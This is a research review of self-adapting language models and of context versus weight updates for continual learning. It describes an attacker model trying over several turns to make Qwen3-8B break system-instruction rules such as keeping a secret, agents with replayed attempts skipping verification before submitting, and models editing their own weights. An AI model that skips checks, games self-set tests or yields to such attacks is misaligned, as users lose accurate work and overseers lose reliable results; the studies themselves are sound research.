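Let θ be the weights of the invoice assistant, *C* the material it has just read, such as Monday's correction, and τ a test of whether it learned anything, such as Friday's invoice. The assistant reads *C* and writes a self-edit *S*. The inner loop fine-tunes the assistant on that text:

θ′ = SFT(θ, *S*).

The outer loop then gives the updated model the test without showing it *C*. The score is the reward *r* for having written *S*. Training should maximise

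*J*(θ) = E[ *r*(*S*, τ, θ) ],

where E means the average over many pairs of material and test, and over the self-edits the model might write for each.

The weights θ matter twice here, because the same model writes the self-edit and then trains on it. The gradient therefore has two parts:

∇*J* = E[ *r* ∇ln π(*S* | *C*) ] + E[ ∇*r* ],

where π(*S* | *C*) is the probability that the model writes *S* after reading *C*. The first part makes a self-edit more likely if it earned a high reward. The second would change the starting weights so that the same self-edit helps more. To compute the second part, the software has to differentiate through the fine-tuning run, as TTT-E2E's outer loop does at considerable expense. With a pass-or-fail reward this is impossible, because the score doesn't change smoothly with the weights.

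*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, the best-known system of this kind. SEAL drops the second part and treats the reward as a fixed number. The inner loop can then be any training procedure, since the outer loop needs only its final score.

The reward still depends on the model that trains on the self-edit. Practice invoices that helped the assistant in an early round may teach it nothing later, so the software can't reuse old scores and has to sample and test new self-edits with the current model in every round. Zweiger and colleagues tried GRPO and the older, related PPO, but found training unstable. They settled on a simpler method, ReST-EM. The model writes several self-edits, the software tests each one, and the model then trains on writing the ones that worked. If the reward is always 1 or 0, this is exactly the first part of the gradient,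 because failed self-edits contribute nothing to it, but no step in training pushes the model away from a bad self-edit.

### What SEAL achieved

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reads a short passage from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. The software trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list, then asks the model questions about the passage without showing it the text. Each round uses 50 passages with five self-edits each. The software tests every self-edit with three random seeds, which makes 750 fine-tuning runs, and keeps the best one for each passage. It then trains the model to write those 50 self-edits. After two rounds, the researchers test the model on 974 questions about 200 new passages.

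| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications from the untrained model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications from the trained model | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Reinforcement learning accounts for only about half of the rise from 33.5% to 47.0%. Implications written by the untrained model added 6.2 points, and training the model to write better ones added another 7.3. When the model learned all 200 passages in one run, which is closer to what the firm needs, reinforcement learning added only 2.8 points. The lead over GPT-4.1 in the first column is about seven questions out of 974, so it is best read as a tie, which is still a good result for a much smaller model.

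Training made the self-edits longer and more detailed, and length alone could explain some of the gain. Zweiger and colleagues checked this by asking the untrained model for longer lists. Longer lists improved the results, but reinforcement learning then improved them further by a similar margin.

The second experiment used puzzles from ARC and the test-time training procedure of Akyürek and colleagues. Here the self-edit is a short form instead of a text. In it, the model chooses which kinds of puzzle variants to train on, whether the loss should cover all tokens or only the answer, the learning rate, and the number of passes through the data. After reinforcement learning on 11 puzzles, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct filled in five forms for each of 8 new ones. When fine-tuned according to each form, the model gave the right answer for 29 of the 40 forms, or 72.5%. Before reinforcement learning the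 figure was 20%, and without any fine-tuning the model solved none of the puzzles.

These percentages are a poor guide to performance on ARC in general, because the researchers picked puzzles that this small model could solve with good settings. One set of settings chosen by people solved all eight, so the model could have scored well by finding a single good set and using it every time. The experiment is decent evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to operate a fine-tuning tool, but it doesn't show that the model adapts its choices to the puzzle.

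SEAL's outer loop is slow. Checking a maths answer takes almost no time, but evaluating one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires fine-tuning a model and then testing its answers. A round of 750 evaluations took about six hours on two H100 chips.

SEAL also forgets. When the researchers updated the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it never collapsed. The reward doesn't discourage this, because each self-edit is tested only on the passage it came from. Zweiger and colleagues suggest lowering the reward when performance on earlier tasks drops.

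The most important omission for Patel's proposal is that the model never chooses whether or when to train. Every passage triggers an update, so the model can't skip a passage that isn't worth learning, wait until it has read more, or write a note instead. This does no harm on SQuAD, where questions about the passage always follow. But in an accounts office, most of what the assistant reads isn't worth storing, and an assistant that trained on all of it would soon start to forget the rules it had learned. Zweiger and colleagues mention a model that decides to update itself, either partway through its reasoning or after finishing a task, but only as a future possibility.

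### When a training call would pay

Suppose a developer gives the assistant a training call, lets it handle a stream of invoices, and rewards it for the total score. Whether reinforcement learning makes such calls more common depends on what they earn. In an invented example, a call costs 2 points for the computing and the delay, and raises the score by 3 points on each of the next 20 tasks. Over the whole stream it earns

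20 × 3 − 2 = +58.

If the episode ends straight after the call, the call earns −2, and training will make it rarer until the model stops using it. Most reinforcement learning on LLMs uses separate problems, each with its own score, so this would happen even if the fine-tuning tool worked perfectly. To prevent it, the developer has to include the reward from later tasks that depend on the lesson. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) does this for learning in context. Its agent makes several attempts in a row, writing a reflection after each, and the reward from later attempts also counts towards earlier ones at a discount. If each later invoice counted for 10% less than the one before, the call would still earn about +22.

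The assistant can usually write a note instead of fine-tuning itself, for a smaller penalty. A note that helps just as much and is penalized 0.5 points earns a net reward of +59.5, so a model free to choose would learn to write notes. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), the model already decides when to save a lesson to a file, and *MetaExp* (2026) trains a model to build up and reuse such experience while its weights stay fixed in use.

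Once the context is full, each new note pushes out an old one. If the old note would still have earned *d* points, the new one is worth only 59.5 − *d*, and the training call is better whenever *d* is more than 1.5. A note earns twice that on a single invoice, so the switch to training would come early. But this assumes that an update works as well as a note. In the experiment with twenty invented facts, an update worked only about 55% as well on the harder questions. At that rate, the training call earns about +31 and is better only when *d* is more than about 28.

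*No Time Like the Present* (2026) provides some evidence that notes lose their effect in long episodes. It gave agents the same summary of their progress either as a note or as a LoRA update. In episodes of more than 30 steps, newer observations crowded out the note and the agent returned to the patterns it had been stuck in, while the update kept working. Software might have prevented this by repeating the note near the end of the context. Notes can also be kept on disk, so the practical question is whether a lesson works as a note at all.

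A training call also has to work often enough at the start for reinforcement learning to pick up on it. If a fraction *q* of early calls succeed and the rest do nothing, the average call earns 60*q* − 2, which is positive as long as one call in 30 works. Failed updates can do damage, though. If a bad one costs 1 point on each of the next 20 tasks, the average becomes

60*q* − 20(1 − *q*) − 2,

and the call pays only if *q* is above 27.5%. In SEAL's puzzle experiment, the untrained model succeeded with 20% of its self-edits, which would be too few here.

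Something like this happened in *ImagineAgent* (2026), which trained a model to use tools while interpreting images. Under reinforcement learning alone, the model called the tools less and less, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on worked examples. A developer could teach a model to use a training call the same way, with examples of sessions in which fine-tuning helped. The examples would also help with exploration by making the model try the call more often. If the model makes the call in only one attempt out of a thousand and GRPO compares eight attempts at a time, fewer than 1% of the groups contain a call to learn from.

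### Giving the model more control

Researchers have since extended SEAL in several directions, mostly by letting the model decide more about how an update works.

In SEAL, people wrote the instruction that tells the model what to produce from a passage, such as a list of implications. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, asked Qwen3-8B to write that instruction itself and to choose the training settings. In one version the model started from scratch each round, and in another it saw an archive of the best and worst instructions so far, which the researchers seeded with four of SEAL's. The table shows accuracy on questions about 200 new passages, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

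| Instruction | Before outer training | Best round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL's "list implications" | 20.3% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| SEAL's "rewrite the passage" | 50.3% | 50.3% | 40.7% |
| The model's own, no archive | 26.3% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| The model's own, with archive | 4.4% | 45.1% | 36.5% |

The model's own instructions worked better than the weaker human-written one but never as well as the stronger. Without the archive, the model drifted towards metaphors and paradoxes, comparing each idea in a passage to something like a gear in a machine. With the archive, it started with a learning rate so high that the update ruined the model, then recovered and ended up combining the two best human-written instructions.

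In both versions the model soon stopped trying new ideas. Each round trains it on the winning instructions, so instructions that are only slightly better quickly replace all the others. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the five instructions in a round rose to 0.98 with the archive and about 0.92 without it. A model learning when to fine-tune itself could get stuck in the same way by settling early on always or never training.

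The fall from 50.3% to 40.7% is more troubling, because the outer loop made a good method worse. Zweiger and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning helped with every instruction they tried, including rewriting. Cheong and colleagues left the original passage out of the training text, used a model that had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, and kept the best two self-edits for each passage instead of one. Any of these changes might explain the difference. The choice between two human-written instructions made a difference of 30 points before any outer training, far more than four rounds of that training made for either instruction.

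A related system, Vetcha and Liu's *SOLAR* (2026), begins with a hand-written collection of strategies for modifying the weights. A model with half a billion weights learns to choose among them and then to combine them, and the system adds new strategies to the collection when they pass a test.

Kaya and Rui (2026), in *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis*, deal with a different weakness of SEAL, whose reward applies to a whole self-edit and doesn't show which part of it helped. Their method, MASS, has the model write practice problems with solutions before it attempts a maths question. A second, smaller model gives each practice problem a weight *s*ᵢ. With a single training step of size η, the update is

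θ′ = θ − η Σᵢ *s*ᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on practice problem *i*. Let *L* be the loss on a correct solution to the real question. Giving problem *i* slightly more weight reduces *L* at the rate

−∂*L*/∂*s*ᵢ = η ∇*L*(θ′) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ).

MASS gives each practice problem its own reward, which is positive if learning from that problem also makes the correct solution more likely, so the model learns which of its practice problems were useful. The actual method takes two training steps and differentiates through both, which requires more memory and computation than SEAL's approach.

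Kaya and Rui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way on 1,000 maths problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.6% to 59.0%, compared with 49.1% for ordinary GRPO and 46.6% using practice problems from the untrained model. Part of the improvement may not come from self-teaching, because the outer loop also rewards the model for solving problems directly, and the comparison doesn't include the trained model without its test-time update. MASS updates the model for every problem and discards the update afterwards. As in SEAL, the model doesn't choose whether to train.

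Models do make that choice in two experiments from November 2026, but without an outer loop. In *AutoMaster*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running GPT-6 Astra tools for launching fine-tuning jobs. The agent writes advice for a teacher model, such as how to check a result. It then collects the teacher's attempts at 1,000 tasks and selects 512 of them for training. After each job, it studies the resulting student model and plans the next job, for up to five rounds.

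When the agent was in charge, the students scored 1.4 to 9.0 points higher than students trained on a random sample of the teacher's successes. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the larger student scored 35.6% instead of 26.6%. The smallest gain is well within the variation between runs. The smaller student did worse on Terminal-Bench when the agent controlled only part of the process than when it trained on the random sample. It scored 22.5% with the random sample, 20.2% when the agent only wrote advice, 17.6% when the agent only selected attempts, and 28.1% when the agent did both.

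This is the closest match to the interface Patel described, and it suggests that a strong model can use a training tool fairly well without reinforcement learning for that purpose. The requirement for early success therefore looks easier to meet than SEAL's results with small models suggest. But the agent trains a different, much smaller model and never changes its own weights. Each round restarts the smaller model from the same checkpoint, so only the agent's written records carry over.

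In the other experiment, reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model edited its own weights directly, without gradients, and often withdrew the edit. The open model, which has 27 billion weights, read and changed them by writing short programs, and compared the edited and unedited versions on the same practice problems.

Its best edit raised one setting by the same amount in every linear-attention layer, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens. The original model often reached the right result but repeated itself until it hit the token limit. The edit therefore made an existing ability more reliable without teaching the model any mathematics. Each session started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show that such improvements accumulate across sessions.

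The decisions to withdraw are more relevant here, because an assistant that trains itself must recognise a bad update. Smaller models from the same family did this badly. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit, the 4-billion model broke itself in every test before withdrawing, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Each had only one session on its own weights, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of scale. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for an agent that works by day and tests edits to its weights on practice tasks at night.

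### Has anyone tested the whole proposal?

As of late November 2026, no published experiment appears to have used reinforcement learning to teach a model when to fine-tune itself, with a reward that depends on later tasks. Existing systems each have some parts of this setup.

| System | What starts an update | Does an outer loop train the model that writes the material? | What the reward covers |
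|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL (Zweiger and colleagues) | Each passage or puzzle | Yes | The same passage or puzzle |
| Self-written instructions (Cheong and colleagues) | Each passage | Yes | The same passage |
| MASS (Kaya and Rui) | Each problem | Yes | The same problem |
| AutoMaster (Chen and colleagues) | The agent's decision | No | No reward |
| Self-rewriting (Fan and colleagues) | The model's decision | No | No reward |
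| Parametric memory (Ren and colleagues) | A full context | Yes | The rest of the episode |
| Patel's proposal | The model's decision | Yes | Later tasks |

The models that decide when to update haven't been trained to make that decision, and the models trained with an outer loop don't get to make it. The system that Ren and colleagues built comes closest to combining the two, since its reward covers what the agent does after an update and the agent can decline to learn anything. But the agent can't train before its context is full, postpone training until it has seen more, or write a note instead of training. The outer loop therefore never tests whether an update is worth more than a note, and the answer would determine whether a model with both tools ever made a training call.

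*Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026) has a different part of the proposal, in that an agent's own decision leads to an update. Reinforcement learning teaches the agent when to hand a problem to a human expert, and the expert's answer becomes a fine-tuning example. But that reinforcement learning is meant to make the best use of the agent's present abilities, so the agent presumably learns to ask when it needs an answer, whether or not the answer would teach it much.

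This gap may exist because the idea is recent. Patel suggested it in October 2025, and a year is not long for an experiment that needs a working inner loop, a stable outer loop and long streams of tasks. Laboratories may also have tried it privately and published nothing. The results so far give no strong reason to expect failure, but they show little more than that a reward can improve the training text a model writes when somebody else has decided that it should train.

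### Cost and suitable environments

At SEAL's speed, a large laboratory could afford the training calls themselves in the outer loop. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 512 attempts in each step of its training. If every attempt included one 30-second call, a step would need about 4.3 hours on two H100 chips, and a thousand steps would take six months. Spread evenly over 200 chips, the same work would take less than two days. These figures are for a model with 7 billion weights, and a leading model would need many times more chip time.

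Faster updates would reduce this. *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to turn a supervisor's written feedback into a LoRA adapter, as Doc-to-LoRA does with documents, so there is no wait for a fine-tuning run.

The later tasks take more compute. In the invented example, the benefit of a call appears over 20 invoices, so 512 attempts would involve more than 10,000 invoices in every step. Luck on those invoices also makes the benefit harder to measure. Running each stream a second time without the update would isolate the update's effect but almost double the compute.

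Even with unlimited computing power, a developer would need the right practice environments, and few exist. SEAL relied on passages that came with questions, which most documents don't have. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the test questions itself while the passage is still in its context. Vetcha and Liu propose something similar for new subjects, with one copy of a model setting questions and another answering them. Either method might reward a model for setting easy questions that its self-edit happens to cover.

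The tasks within a stream must also share lessons. In the banking tasks that Tablan and colleagues used, a training call would have brought almost no reward unless the same task came up again. The lessons must also differ from one stream to the next. If every practice firm entered freight separately, the outer loop would teach the base model to do so, and the assistant would not need to learn it on the job.

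A developer could meet these requirements with a program that invents firms, gives each one random bookkeeping rules and generates invoices with the correct entries. This environment would be cheap to build and would score answers reliably. But any rule that a program can generate and check will usually fit in a sentence, and the assistant would do better to write it down. A training call is more useful for skills that are hard to describe, such as telling a macrophage from a speck on a slide, or editing a video the way Patel likes it. Somebody has to collect real examples of those skills and judge the results for each laboratory or client in the practice data.

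## Context and weight updates compared in the same tests

Although nobody has tested Patel's whole proposal, several groups have compared context and weight updates. They give a model a series of tasks, let it keep its experience in its context, its weights or both, and compare the scores. In the most closely controlled experiment, context helps much more than weight updates, and combining them helps slightly more than context alone. In another, weight updates do much better. Much of the difference between these results comes from what the models had to learn and how much information the feedback contained.

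### Measuring what experience adds

An invoice assistant that gets 90% of entries right in its third month may have learned a lot, or it may have been that good on its first day. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system twice on the same tasks. In one run it keeps its earlier experience, and in the other it starts afresh on every task. They define normalised gain as

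(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀),

where *r*₁ is the average reward with experience, *r*₀ the average without it and *r*ₘₐₓ the highest possible. An assistant that scores 60% afresh and 70% with experience has gained 10 of the 40 points available, or 25%.

A high gain doesn't always mean good performance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had a gain of 18.2%, but it performed barely better than GPT-5.4 with no memory.

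Normalised gain also doesn't show whether the assistant forgot its first lessons while learning later ones. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, therefore train a model in stages and test it on every stage each time. Let *R*(*i*, *j*) be its accuracy on stage *j* after training on stage *i*, with *R*(0, *j*) for the original model. For *K* stages, backward transfer is

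BWT = 1/(*K* − 1) × Σ [*R*(*K*, *k*) − *R*(*k*, *k*)], for *k* from 1 to *K* − 1,

and forward transfer is

FWT = 1/(*K* − 1) × Σ [*R*(*k* − 1, *k*) − *R*(0, *k*)], for *k* from 2 to *K*.

Suppose the assistant trains on three kinds of invoice, one after another, with these invented results.

| Latest training | Freight | Credit notes | Foreign currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 40% | 20% |
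| Freight | 80% | 46% | 22% |
| Credit notes | 70% | 85% | 30% |
| Foreign currency | 62% | 79% | 75% |

By the end, the assistant has lost 18 points on freight and 6 on credit notes since it trained on them, so backward transfer averages −12 points. Before it trained on credit notes, it already scored 6 points higher on them than the original model, and the equivalent gain for foreign currency was 10 points, so forward transfer averages +8 points. A method that never changes the model scores zero on both measures, so a good backward transfer score may only mean that the model had learned nothing it could forget.

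Other researchers use the same names for different quantities. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) measures forward transfer as the average accuracy on all later stages, without subtracting the original model's accuracy. In the example, that would give 33%.

### Agents that meet related tasks

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 17 November 2026) reports the closest comparison so far. The agent, Qwen3.5-9B, had 109 tasks in four environments: fixing faults in xarray, a Python library (22); organising files and payments in simulated apps (21); taking measurements in a simulated laboratory (22); and repairing queries to a financial database (44). It worked through each environment separately, in five different task orders.

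The agent makes 16 attempts at each new task, adapts, makes 16 more attempts at the same task and adapts again before moving on. Only the first 16 attempts count towards its score, so the score measures what the agent learned from earlier tasks. The agent never receives a human demonstration or a stronger model's answer.

The context method replays whole past attempts, including the environment's responses and the final result, using up to about 76,000 tokens of context. It keeps either the best attempt from each round or only successful ones. When the space is full, it either drops the oldest attempt or stops adding new ones. The weight methods train a LoRA adapter with GRPO or with SDPO (self-distillation from feedback).

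| What the agent carries forward | xarray | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| SDPO updates | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO updates | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Replayed attempts | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Replayed attempts and SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
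| Replayed attempts and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

The replay rows use the policy with the best average, which keeps only successful attempts and stops when the context is full. On average, GRPO alone adds 8.2 points, replay alone adds 20.6, and the two together add 22.8. If the agent learned entirely different things from each, the combined gain might be 28.8 points, so most of what it learns from GRPO is apparently also available from the replayed attempts.

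The combination beat replay alone by 2.2 points, with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.0, so this comparison is inconclusive by itself. The better evidence is that adding GRPO raised the average under all four replay policies, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. Under the policy with the largest gain, GRPO helped in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. Under the other three, it helped in only 13 or 14, which could be chance, since 20 flips of a fair coin give 14 or more heads about 6% of the time.

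GRPO also relies on repetition that the firm can't provide, since the agent makes 32 graded attempts at every task. Replay also benefits from having more attempts in which to find a success, but it could still work with one attempt per task.

Asawa and colleagues found that, with frontier models too, keeping the full history is hard to beat. Their six tasks include querying an unfamiliar database, forecasting disease outbreaks and playing poker, and each has hidden regularities that a system can discover only through experience. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, had a normalised gain of 25.4%. With GPT-5.4, the gain was 20.1% with the full history, 7.8% with a notepad and 8.6% with ACE, which maintains a playbook of short lessons. ACE cost $63 a run, compared with $18 for the full history.

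The conclusion that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems is a little too strong. Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones, gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4 at the same cost as the full history. The full-history result also has a 95% margin of error of 9.1 points, so even its lead over ACE is uncertain. The result is still evidence against expecting a model's own notes to capture whatever matters in its experience.

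More experience didn't always help. In the database task, the software renames tables and changes data formats halfway through, and agents often kept early beliefs that feedback had shown to be wrong. With GPT-5.4 and its full history, almost all the gain came from adapting to each new version of a task after feedback on it, rather than from carrying over earlier lessons. In the epidemiology task, no system learned much, apparently because misleading correlations hid the real pattern.

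According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), the AgentCL benchmark (Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses controlled series of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test an agent's memory and whether it can combine what it learned in different tasks.

### Skipped checks

With replayed attempts, Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents searched the code less, looked up app instructions less often and finished in fewer steps. But they skipped checks that the new task needed.

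In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people. One agent with replayed attempts alone found the right bill and roommates but requested $31.25 from each instead of $29.75, and submitted without checking. An agent with both replay and GRPO requested the right amount and read the requests back before submitting. Adding GRPO raised successes from 10 of 16 attempts to all 16, and the share of attempts in which the agent inspected the result from 6% to 44%.

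The database tasks show the same pattern over time. With replay alone, agents increasingly submitted a repaired query without first running one. When the researchers added GRPO, checking declined at first and then recovered. Agents in the other environments kept most of the time they had saved on searching. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that GRPO corrects habits that the replayed attempts encourage but the current task doesn't reward. SDPO didn't restore checking consistently, possibly because its teacher also relies on text in its context and may take the same shortcuts.

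The experiment doesn't establish that the extra checks caused the extra successes, though that explanation is plausible. In one database task, every attempt failed under every method because the grader required a row order that the instructions didn't mention and that running the query couldn't have revealed. In a laboratory task, all 16 attempts with replay succeeded although the agents never inspected the material while heating it. The original model passed once without heating it, because any reading above −10 °C indicated the right box. A better test would force agents to check, or prevent them from checking, and compare the results.

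The firm could face the same problem if it put old invoices in the context. The assistant might copy last month's freight entry without checking whether this supplier has quoted a delivered price.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested how much agents trained with both methods retain in their weights once the replayed attempts are removed. Given the same tasks again, one such agent solved 43.8% on xarray with both its adapter and its context, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the context. The adapter alone also beat the original model on the laboratory and database tasks, but did worse than the original model on the app tasks. Some of the learning would therefore survive into a new session, though the agents had already practised these tasks.

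### New subjects, changed facts and drifting trends

Harrington and colleagues compared eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, in settings where the work changes. GEPA and ACE change the text in the context. SFT, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO change the weights. Cartridges train a small cache, and In-Place TTT temporarily updates some weights while the model reads.

Harrington and colleagues describe SDPO as sequential preference training, in which the model learns to favour its high-scoring answers over its low-scoring ones. Mirtaheri and colleagues and Fallah and colleagues use the name for self-distillation from feedback, as Hübotter and colleagues did when they introduced it. The SDPO results in the July paper therefore can't confirm or contradict those in the other papers. The July paper's version of SDFT also differs from the original in using the model from the previous stage as the teacher.

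In the first setting, the model learned to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA's accuracy on finance rose by almost 40 points and then fell nearly back to its starting level during the biology stage. ACE showed a milder version of the same pattern. Only SDFT ended at or above the original model's score on all three tasks. Cartridges and In-Place TTT hardly improved.

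GEPA's loss may be less serious than it looks. Each subject requires a different answer format, and the grader gives no credit for a right answer in the wrong format. A prompt rewritten for biology could therefore ruin the finance score even if the model had lost no financial knowledge. The experiment also carries a single prompt from one subject to the next, but a firm could save a separate prompt for each kind of work and switch between them.

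The second setting tested knowledge of facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, which the researchers call "catastrophic memorizing". GRPO improved on changed facts without getting worse on unchanged ones.

An appendix to the same paper weakens this result considerably. Many of the Wikipedia edits only changed formatting or wording, so the researchers removed them and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. SDFT then no longer damaged unchanged facts, but neither SDFT nor SFT learned the changed ones. GRPO and the preference-trained model reached about 0.22 on the last set of changes, compared with 0.17 for the original model. Each weight method made only one pass through the training facts,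 while O'Neill and colleagues needed many different texts about a fact to teach it well. The appendix also lists the test facts separately from the training facts. If the two sets don't overlap, the scores don't measure whether a model stored what it was taught.

In the third setting, the model read companies' annual reports, year by year from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether the share price would rise over the next 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on future years climbed to about 62%, while Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58%. GEPA, ACE and GRPO became less accurate on future years. GRPO's decline makes sense because a share price can rise for reasons unrelated to the report, and the reward then reinforces a bad argument. But each year has only 50 test reports, so the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of 7 percentage points. A model that came to favour one answer would also score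 well in any year when most shares moved that way.

The fourth setting used chains of web tasks, such as creating an email label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. ACE raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step Gmail chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, and SFT raised Qwen3-8B's from zero to 40.0%. These results don't directly compare context with weight updates, because the models differ in size and the smaller one trained on successful attempts by larger models. Both methods helped at every chain length, but the smaller model completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains after SFT.

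Harrington and colleagues conclude that different kinds of change call for different updates, which is well supported. They also conclude that prompt-based methods are insufficient in most settings, but this depends heavily on tests that allowed only one evolving prompt or playbook, and on facts that most of the methods that update weights also failed to learn.

### Learning to resist an attacker

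The strongest result for weight updates comes from an adversarial task. Fallah and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B system instructions containing several rules, such as a required format or a secret to keep. Another model, posing as the user, had up to three turns to make Qwen3-8B break a rule, and learned from each failed attack. Qwen3-8B faced 100 such scenarios once each, in five groups of twenty.

Each scenario happens only once, which rules out GRPO because it needs several attempts at the same scenario. CLaaS stores each attempt and trains a LoRA adapter on it several times while the agent continues working. The methods tested were SDPO and two reinforcement learning methods that need only one attempt, PPO and REINFORCE++.

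| Method | Success on later groups | Forgetting | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | | 27.2% |
| Feedback in context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

The first column is the fairest comparison, because the final score includes scenarios the model has trained on. SDPO still leads the context method by 33 points in that column. Much of this lead comes from repeated training on stored attempts. SDPO's final score was 45.3% when each attempt stayed available for only one update, and 75.2% when it stayed for up to fifty. REINFORCE++ also improved with more reuse, up to 25 updates, but collapsed at fifty as the stored attempts became too unlike the current model.

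This is encouraging for the firm because the method learns from one attempt at each task. But the context method was so weak that the model did worse with it than with no experience. It had only 20,000 tokens, which it filled with attackers' messages and verdicts, leaving out the defender's responses. The model therefore had no successful defences to copy, whereas the best policy in the November experiment consisted entirely of successes.

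The lesson was also easy to put into words. After a failure, the SDPO teacher received feedback with a reminder that system instructions take priority over a user's requests. A carefully optimised prompt could include the same reminder, perhaps with advice on common tricks, but Fallah and colleagues didn't test one. Their result is good evidence that a model can learn a general habit from about a hundred experiences through weight updates, but much weaker evidence that it can't learn the same habit from context.

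### Why the results differ

| Study | Model | Length of the series | Feedback | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 21 to 44 tasks | Tests or goals passed, and some errors | Context, slightly improved by GRPO |
| Harrington and colleagues | Mostly Qwen3-8B | 3 to 6 stages of about 500 examples | Correct answers or scores | Depends on the setting |
| Fallah and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 100 scenarios | Verdict and written correction | Weights |
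| Asawa and colleagues | Frontier models | Up to 90 problems per task | Varies by task | Weight updates not tested |

A longer series should favour weight updates, because they usually need more examples than context does. The November experiment hints at this. Its database series was about twice as long as the others, and was the only one in which GRPO alone did slightly better than the best replay policy, with 33.1% against 32.7%. But replay was unusually weak in that environment, so length may not be the reason. Even a hundred tasks would be a few days' work in a busy accounts office, and nobody has run the comparison over several months.

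Similarity between the tasks matters at least as much. The 21 app tasks in the November experiment come from seven templates with three versions each, so an old solution often needs just a few changes. Replay raised success on these tasks by 20 points. An agent given memories from the other environments instead did worse on them than one with no memories. The three subjects in the July experiment have even less in common, and a prompt with advice for one is of little use for the next.

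Context helped even when it had room for only a few earlier tasks. On xarray, the policy that keeps the best attempt from each round and stops when full could hold only about three of the 21 earlier tasks, yet it raised success from 13.4% to 35.6%. An agent can apparently learn most of what it needs to know about navigating a repository and running the tests from a few worked examples. Space would matter much more if every task depended on its own rule, as in Tablan and colleagues' banking tests. The assistant could learn how the ledger works from three remembered invoices, but not the exceptions for forty suppliers.

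The results differ most sharply for SDPO, which was the best method against the attacker but lowered the average in the November experiment. The quality of the feedback probably explains the difference. Against the attacker, the feedback included both the specific mistake and the general lesson, and each attempt ended with a short reply. In the November experiment, an agent that failed after 40 steps might learn only that three of its five tests had passed. When another attempt had succeeded, the SDPO teacher received that attempt instead, but it could have followed a very different plan. Malde reported similar trouble when training on long tasks. SDPO also took three training steps per task in the November experiment, while GRPO took eight, so SDPO's poor result may be partly due to the settings.

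### What small models can show about frontier systems

All the direct comparisons use models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Researchers can change these models' weights freely and repeat an experiment enough times to measure how much the results vary by chance, as Mirtaheri and colleagues did with 300 runs. These experiments can show that an effect exists, such as GRPO improving how an agent uses its context, and can identify bad methods with little compute. But they can't show how much context and weight updates would each contribute in a frontier model.

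A larger model might widen or narrow the gap. It should make better use of the same replayed attempts, which would favour context, but self-distillation should also improve with size, as it did in the SDFT experiments. A model that reasons before acting might keep checking its work without GRPO. Mirtaheri et al. and Harrington et al. both turned this reasoning off in the models they adapted.

Results from frontier models also leave unclear whether more capable models learn more from experience. With the full history in context, Asawa and colleagues measured a gain of 16.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and 6.2% for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than Claude Sonnet 4.6, though their margins of error overlap. General ability is therefore a poor guide to how much a model learns from experience. Newer models have since replaced all four.

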